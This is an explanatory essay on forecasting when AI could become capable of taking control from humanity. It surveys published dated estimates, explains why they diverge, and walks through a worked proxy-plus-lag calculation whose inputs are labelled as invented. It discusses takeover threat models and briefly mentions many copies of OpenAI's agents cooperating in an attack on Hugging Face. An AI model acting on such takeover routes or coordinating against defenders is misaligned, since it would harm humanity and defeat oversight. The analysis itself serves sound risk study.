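Before there were useful trends in AI performance, forecasters compared computers with the human brain. As AI Futures Project recounts, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computation needed to train a brain-sized system, had a median of 2050. A later model that added the effect of AI on research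 originally gave 2040, but with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Another method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. In late 2025 the leading companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. Growth like this has always levelled off in other industries, and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI, let alone to the ability to take over.

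In 2021, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that general AI would arrive in 2049. The estimate moved to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. By December 2025, combined forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold had a median of 2030. Surveys of researchers have produced later dates, such as 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey described earlier. None of these forecasts or surveys covered whether people could stop the AI.

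Superforecasters have underestimated some AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Their answers to Carlsmith's premises gave an 80% chance that powerful systems would be feasible but implied only about a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, which shows how much the probability of a proxy can differ from the probability of disempowerment itself.

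The table collects the main dated estimates.

| Forecaster and date | Target | Estimate | Conditions | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung | Capacity: AI that would succeed if it tried | Feasible by 2100 | No disaster that halts technology | Argument from larger models and more computing power |
| Alexander, 2026 | Capacity: point of no return | Median gap of 10 years after AGI, itself 50% by 2034 | None stated | Judgement |
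| Christiano, November 2026, as Zvi reports | Potential takeover | Within 6 to 12 months | Present pace continues | Not stated |
| Zvi, November 2026 | Capacity: point of no return | Realistic but unlikely in 2027 | None stated | Judgement |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Event: takeover and near-extinction | 2030 in one ending | Companies keep racing | Detailed scenario |
| Harms, 2025 | Event: loss of control of the Earth | Most likely mainly in 2028 | None stated | Judgement |
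| Anthropic researchers, September 2026 | Event: extinction | Non-zero chance within a decade | None stated | Judgement |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Proxy: automated coder | 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, 90% by 2085 | None stated | Model, adjusted by judgement |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Proxy: automated coder | Median of mid-2028 | None stated | Model, adjusted by judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Proxy: superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Model and METR's study |
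| Greenblatt, 2025 | Proxy: ability to automate AI research | 25% within 4 years, 50% within 8 | Capability need not be in use | Trends and judgement |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Proxy: full automation of AI research | Around 2030 or 2031 | None stated | Judgement |

### People who won't give a date or expect slow progress

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are certain of the danger but decline to say when it will come. In their *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. He could see that a bomb was possible but could not have known that the first test was six years away. They think people may not know when dangerous AI will arrive until it is too late to act, and should therefore act without a date.

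Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI keeps arriving sooner than forecasters expect, as the Metaculus estimates and the mathematics medal show. But some forecasts, such as Moravec's 2010, have been too early, and the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back in 2025 and later brought them forward again. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can name the year, but governments and companies still have to decide how much to spend on precautions now. A rough probability that AI could disempower humanity by 2030 would help them, even though it wouldn't identify the year. Zvi suggests a test for plans that doesn't require a date. A plan is bad if it fails when superintelligence arrives in 2027 or if it has no fallback when progress takes longer.

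Other people doubt that knowing when powerful AI will arrive helps much in predicting disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to hand over power slowly, so they think better AI need not bring a takeover closer. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, says that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Lee expects AI to depend on people for much longer than Cotra expects. They disagree about when AI will be physically self-sufficient, which is closer to the capacity to disempower humanity than an automated coder is. This is one of the few numerical disagreements between named forecasters about anything near that capacity.

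### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the spread in these estimates comes from differing definitions. Alexander defines AGI as AI that does 90% of knowledge-work jobs, while a TED-AI matches the best experts at virtually everything. His median estimate is that AGI would take four years to become obviously smarter than the greatest geniuses in 90% of fields. Two people who agree on how AI progresses each year could therefore date the arrival of AGI several years apart.

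Feedback in AI research matters more. If AI speeds up the research, and the resulting AI speeds it up further, each improvement may come faster than the last. Lifland expects time horizons to grow this way, because AI that was better than people at planning and correcting its mistakes would eventually beat them at tasks of any length. He thinks going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require more new skills than going from hundred-year to five-hundred-year tasks.

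A small difference in this acceleration can move a forecast by decades. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes d months and each later doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after

T = d / (1 − r)

months. If d is 4 and r is 0.9, that takes 40 months. If r is 0.99, it takes 400 months, or about 33 years, and if r is 1 it never happens. This simplifies Lifland's model, which measures progress mainly by computing power and better algorithms, but the same sensitivity affects the model itself. The first few doublings look almost identical in all three cases, so past data can't settle which is right. Lifland gave accelerating trends a 45% weight in the original model and about 90% in the newer one, largely on the strength of his reasoning about skills.

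Acceleration may also run into limits. Greenblatt's median guess is that automated research would produce four or five years of progress, at the usual pace, in one year. He argues that AI companies can train AI on small research tasks with measurable results, and that many small improvements to models add up. Patel replied that many researchers were looking for better reasoning methods in 2022, but finding them seems to have required enormous amounts of computing power. If experiments remain the bottleneck, a million automated researchers could spend much of their time waiting for chips. Greenblatt accepts that computing power helps a great deal, but thinks researchers with excellent judgement who made no programming errors would still go much faster.

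Even very intelligent AI may need time to gain physical power. Alexander estimates a 25% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do nearly all of them, and a 50% chance that it will within ten. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread through workplaces after they became useful for most jobs. AI could help companies install it, but regulators can slow its spread. In 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt says a huge source of uncertainty is how far intellectual work can substitute for missiles or robots in a takeover. Some of the routes he describes require people to have already built a robot army, while others require only new technology or human helpers.

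Finally, most proxy forecasts don't account for the defences AI would face. Suppose two people accept that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. One expects it to produce superintelligence within months, while governments still use today's security, so she expects AI to be capable of disempowering humanity by 2028. The other expects chip shortages to slow it down, and companies to use the same AI to repair their software and monitor one another's systems. He might put the date at 2045 without disputing any of the evidence about AI research.

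## Working out a date, with numbers

A forecaster who relies on a proxy, such as automated AI research, still has to estimate how long AI would then take to become capable of disempowering humanity. She can estimate the proxy's date and this delay separately, then add them. The forecast below does this with invented dates, delays and probabilities.

### The definition

At the end of 2026, a forecaster wants to estimate the first year in which all running copies of one developer's best model would together have at least a 25% chance of permanently taking control of the world from humanity in a single attempt. The copies start with the access businesses ordinarily give such models and face whatever defences people have that year.

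She counts all the copies because they may cooperate, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. She leaves out other AI because much of it would be working for the defenders. She uses the defences of the year in question because she wants to know when people will be in danger. Any further access the copies could gain during the attempt counts towards their odds, so she doesn't have to decide in advance whether restrictions on AI will hold.

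The end state is lasting control by the AI systems themselves, whether or not people survive. This leaves out gradual disempowerment and dictators who use AI, which need separate forecasts because automated research is a poor guide to the timing of either.

She chooses 25% because she wants to forecast. A government planning precautions would also need the date for a lower threshold. She assumes for now that nobody deliberately slows AI development and that AI will eventually cross the threshold.

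### Adding a lag to a proxy

Her proxy is AI that can do all the research at an AI company as well as the best human researchers. She gives it a 0.3 chance of arriving in 2028, 0.4 in 2031 and 0.3 in 2037. Each year stands for a range of years around it.

In a real forecast, these dates could come from a trend. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published Kokotajlo's inputs for an easier milestone, the automated coder. He thought AI was making software engineers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The time remaining is then

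5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives the spring of 2028. He treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for the present speed-up. With that figure, the same formula gives about 44 months, or the spring of 2030. Uncertainty about a single input therefore moves the date by two years.

The lag is harder to estimate. In that time, automated research has to produce better AI, and that AI has to become able to get the resources it needs and overcome people's defences. The forecaster assigns a probability of 0.3 to a lag of one year, 0.4 to three years and 0.3 to eight. One year might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly and found a way to take over without building robots first. Eight years might be necessary if computing power ran short and defences kept improving.

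Researchers have modelled only part of such a lag. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate them all. Its best guess is that the second kind needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, counting both computing power and better algorithms. Leaving aside any resistance, that increase would take four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year and two years if it grew a hundredfold a year.

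If P is the year the proxy arrives and L is the lag in years, AI becomes capable in year T = P + L. If the lag doesn't depend on when the proxy arrives, the probability of each combination is the probability of its P times the probability of its L. The table lists all nine combinations in order of date.

| Proxy arrives (invented) | Lag in years (invented) | AI becomes capable | Probability | Cumulative total |
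|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 | 2029 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 9% |
| 2028 | 3 | 2031 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% | 21% |
| 2031 | 1 | 2032 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | 33% |
| 2031 | 3 | 2034 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 49% |
| 2028 | 8 | 2036 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 58% |
| 2037 | 1 | 2038 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 67% |
| 2031 | 8 | 2039 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | 79% |
| 2037 | 3 | 2040 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% | 91% |
| 2037 | 8 | 2045 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 100% |

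The total probability is 49% by 2034 and 58% by 2036, so the median is 2036. Adding the median proxy date, 2031, to the median lag of three years would have given 2034. Slightly different inputs would have made 2034 the median, because its total is only one percentage point short of 50%. The forecaster should therefore also publish a range. She gives an 82% chance to the years from 2031 to 2040.

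### Changing one assumption at a time

Stronger defences might double every lag, since AI would have to improve for longer before it could overcome them. The median would then move to 2039, the earliest date from 2029 to 2030, and the latest from 2045 to 2053.

Suppose the original lags hold, but there is a 20% chance that AI never crosses the threshold, because governments agree on a lasting ban or defences always keep pace. Every probability in the table shrinks by a fifth, and the total doesn't pass 50% until 2038. Among the futures in which AI does cross the threshold, the median is still 2036. Two forecasters who agree on every probability could therefore publish different dates, 2036 if they count only those futures and 2038 if they count all of them.

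A forecaster might also think an eight-year lag is too long. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project argues that AI will speed up hardware design and production, so it is quite unlikely to take more than five years to get from automated coding to matching the best experts at nearly everything. He therefore capped that interval in most of his simulations. In a quarter of them he also set a minimum of six months, in case some steps can't be hurried. If the forecaster shortens her longest lag to five years, her median becomes 2034.

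The proxy may also arrive sooner than she assumed, as Lifland and colleagues now expect. Changing its probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 shifts the median more than any other change here.

| Change to the invented inputs | Chance by 2030 | Median | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 2036 | 91% |
| All lags doubled | 9% | 2039 | 58% |
| 20% chance that AI never crosses the threshold | 7% | 2038 | 73% |
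| Longest lag of five years | 9% | 2034 | 91% |
| Proxy probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 18% | 2032 | 97% |

Doubling the lags delays the median by three years, and the 20% chance of "never" delays it by two. Together they delay it by seven years, to 2043, which is two years more than the sum of their separate effects.

### When the proxy and the lag move together

The calculation assumes that the lag is unrelated to how early the proxy arrives. This is probably wrong, because whatever makes AI research fast before the proxy arrives is likely to keep it fast afterwards. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would start later and take about 50% longer, lasting from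 late 2027 to mid-2029.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model shows the same pattern. With Lifland's inputs, AI's self-improvement was at least as explosive as the group had assumed for *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Part of this difference comes from the group's assumption that AI which quickly gets better at coding also tends to get better at choosing experiments. The group also told a reader that it projects slower growth in computing power and the number of human researchers in later years. Progress after a late proxy would then be slower.

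Kokotajlo isn't sure that the correlation runs this way. If the proxy comes late, companies will have accumulated enormous amounts of computing power by then, and AI might improve extremely fast once it can do the research. A late proxy also gives people more time to prepare defences, which could lengthen the lag, and more time to become dependent on AI, which could shorten it.

Suppose early proxy dates do tend to be followed by short lags. The forecaster can keep her original probabilities for each proxy date and each lag, but change how often they occur together.

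| Proxy arrives | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 18% | 9% | 3% |
| 2031 | 9% | 22% | 9% |
| 2037 | 3% | 9% | 18% |

The chance that AI becomes capable in 2029 doubles from 9% to 18%, and so does the chance that it takes until 2045. The median moves to 2034. If Kokotajlo's doubt is right and early proxies tend to have long lags, the first and last rows swap, each extreme has only a 3% chance, and the median stays at 2036. A planner who has to be ready for the earliest plausible date should care more about this correlation than about the median, because the chance of capable AI by 2029 ranges from 3% to 18% depending on the correlation.

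### Direct judgement and working backwards

A forecaster could skip the proxy and directly judge when AI will be capable of taking over. Paul Christiano did something close to this in a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He gave perhaps a one in three chance that superintelligence will exist within a year if development does not slow. He meant AI that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

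Direct judgement can use evidence that doesn't fit any trend, and it avoids errors from a badly chosen proxy. But other people can't easily see what it is based on, and it may not be stable. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's early 2026 update first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then decided he was close to Lifland on two of the main milestones. He admitted that his views weren't very stable on reflection.

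Models can be badly wrong too. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was somewhat encouraged that three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they accepted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates to calculate how much AI was speeding up progress. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they calculated.

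Using a proxy and a lag lets people check part of the forecast early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to be more precise and include predictions for the time before powerful AI arrives. The invented forecast includes an earlier prediction of this kind. If the proxy arrives in 2028, the median for takeover-capable AI moves to 2031, and if 2028 ends without it, the median moves to 2038.

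It is also possible to work backwards from a probability of catastrophe. If a takeover requires capable AI, then

P(capable by year t) = P(takeover by t) / P(takeover by t, given capable by t).

Suppose somebody gives a 6% chance of an AI takeover by 2040. If capable AI would have a 20% chance of taking over by then, the chance that it will exist is 6% divided by 20%, or 30%. If it would have a 10% chance of taking over, the chance that it will exist is 60%. A 5% chance of taking over would give 120%, which is impossible, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

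The result therefore depends heavily on a number that is very hard to estimate, and the starting figure is no more certain. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited two groups of 11 people who disagreed strongly about the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group included nine superforecasters, and the other consisted of domain experts.

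Both probabilities must also be estimated under the same conditions. Christiano told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Dividing that 10% by his one in three chance of superintelligence doesn't show that superintelligence would have a 30% chance of taking over within the year, because he assumed that nobody slows down only when estimating the one in three. He put the risk of takeover significantly higher if developers go full speed ahead.

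A proxy and a lag work best when the proxy has good data and the forecaster expects to update her estimate. Direct judgement is better for routes without a useful proxy, such as political manipulation, or when someone close to the research has evidence that public trends don't yet reflect. Working backwards is mainly useful for finding contradictions between published estimates.

### Judging someone else's forecast

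Checking a forecast starts with establishing what event it predicts. In November 2026, Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In the replies that Zvi collected, one person asked what people meant by losing control, and an OpenAI employee observed that some used the phrase for extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment. Once the event is clear, there are four faults to check for.

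- The forecaster hasn't stated the defences. The sign is that all the evidence concerns AI, and the date would stay the same if governments doubled their spending on security.
- The forecaster passes off a proxy as the target. The sign is a forecast that relies on coding or research trends and ends in a takeover date, with no estimate of the time in between.
- The forecaster confuses capability with the event. The sign is that she gives AI's good behaviour as a reason to expect capable AI later, or treats a year without a takeover as proof that no AI could have managed one.
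- Somebody quotes a median, or any other probability, without its conditions. The sign is a bare number with no "if". Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project itself had not made clear whether its dates allowed for government action to slow AI down. They now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's higher risk for a race without precautions, but the headline leaves it out. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, give a figure close to 50%, which applies if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.
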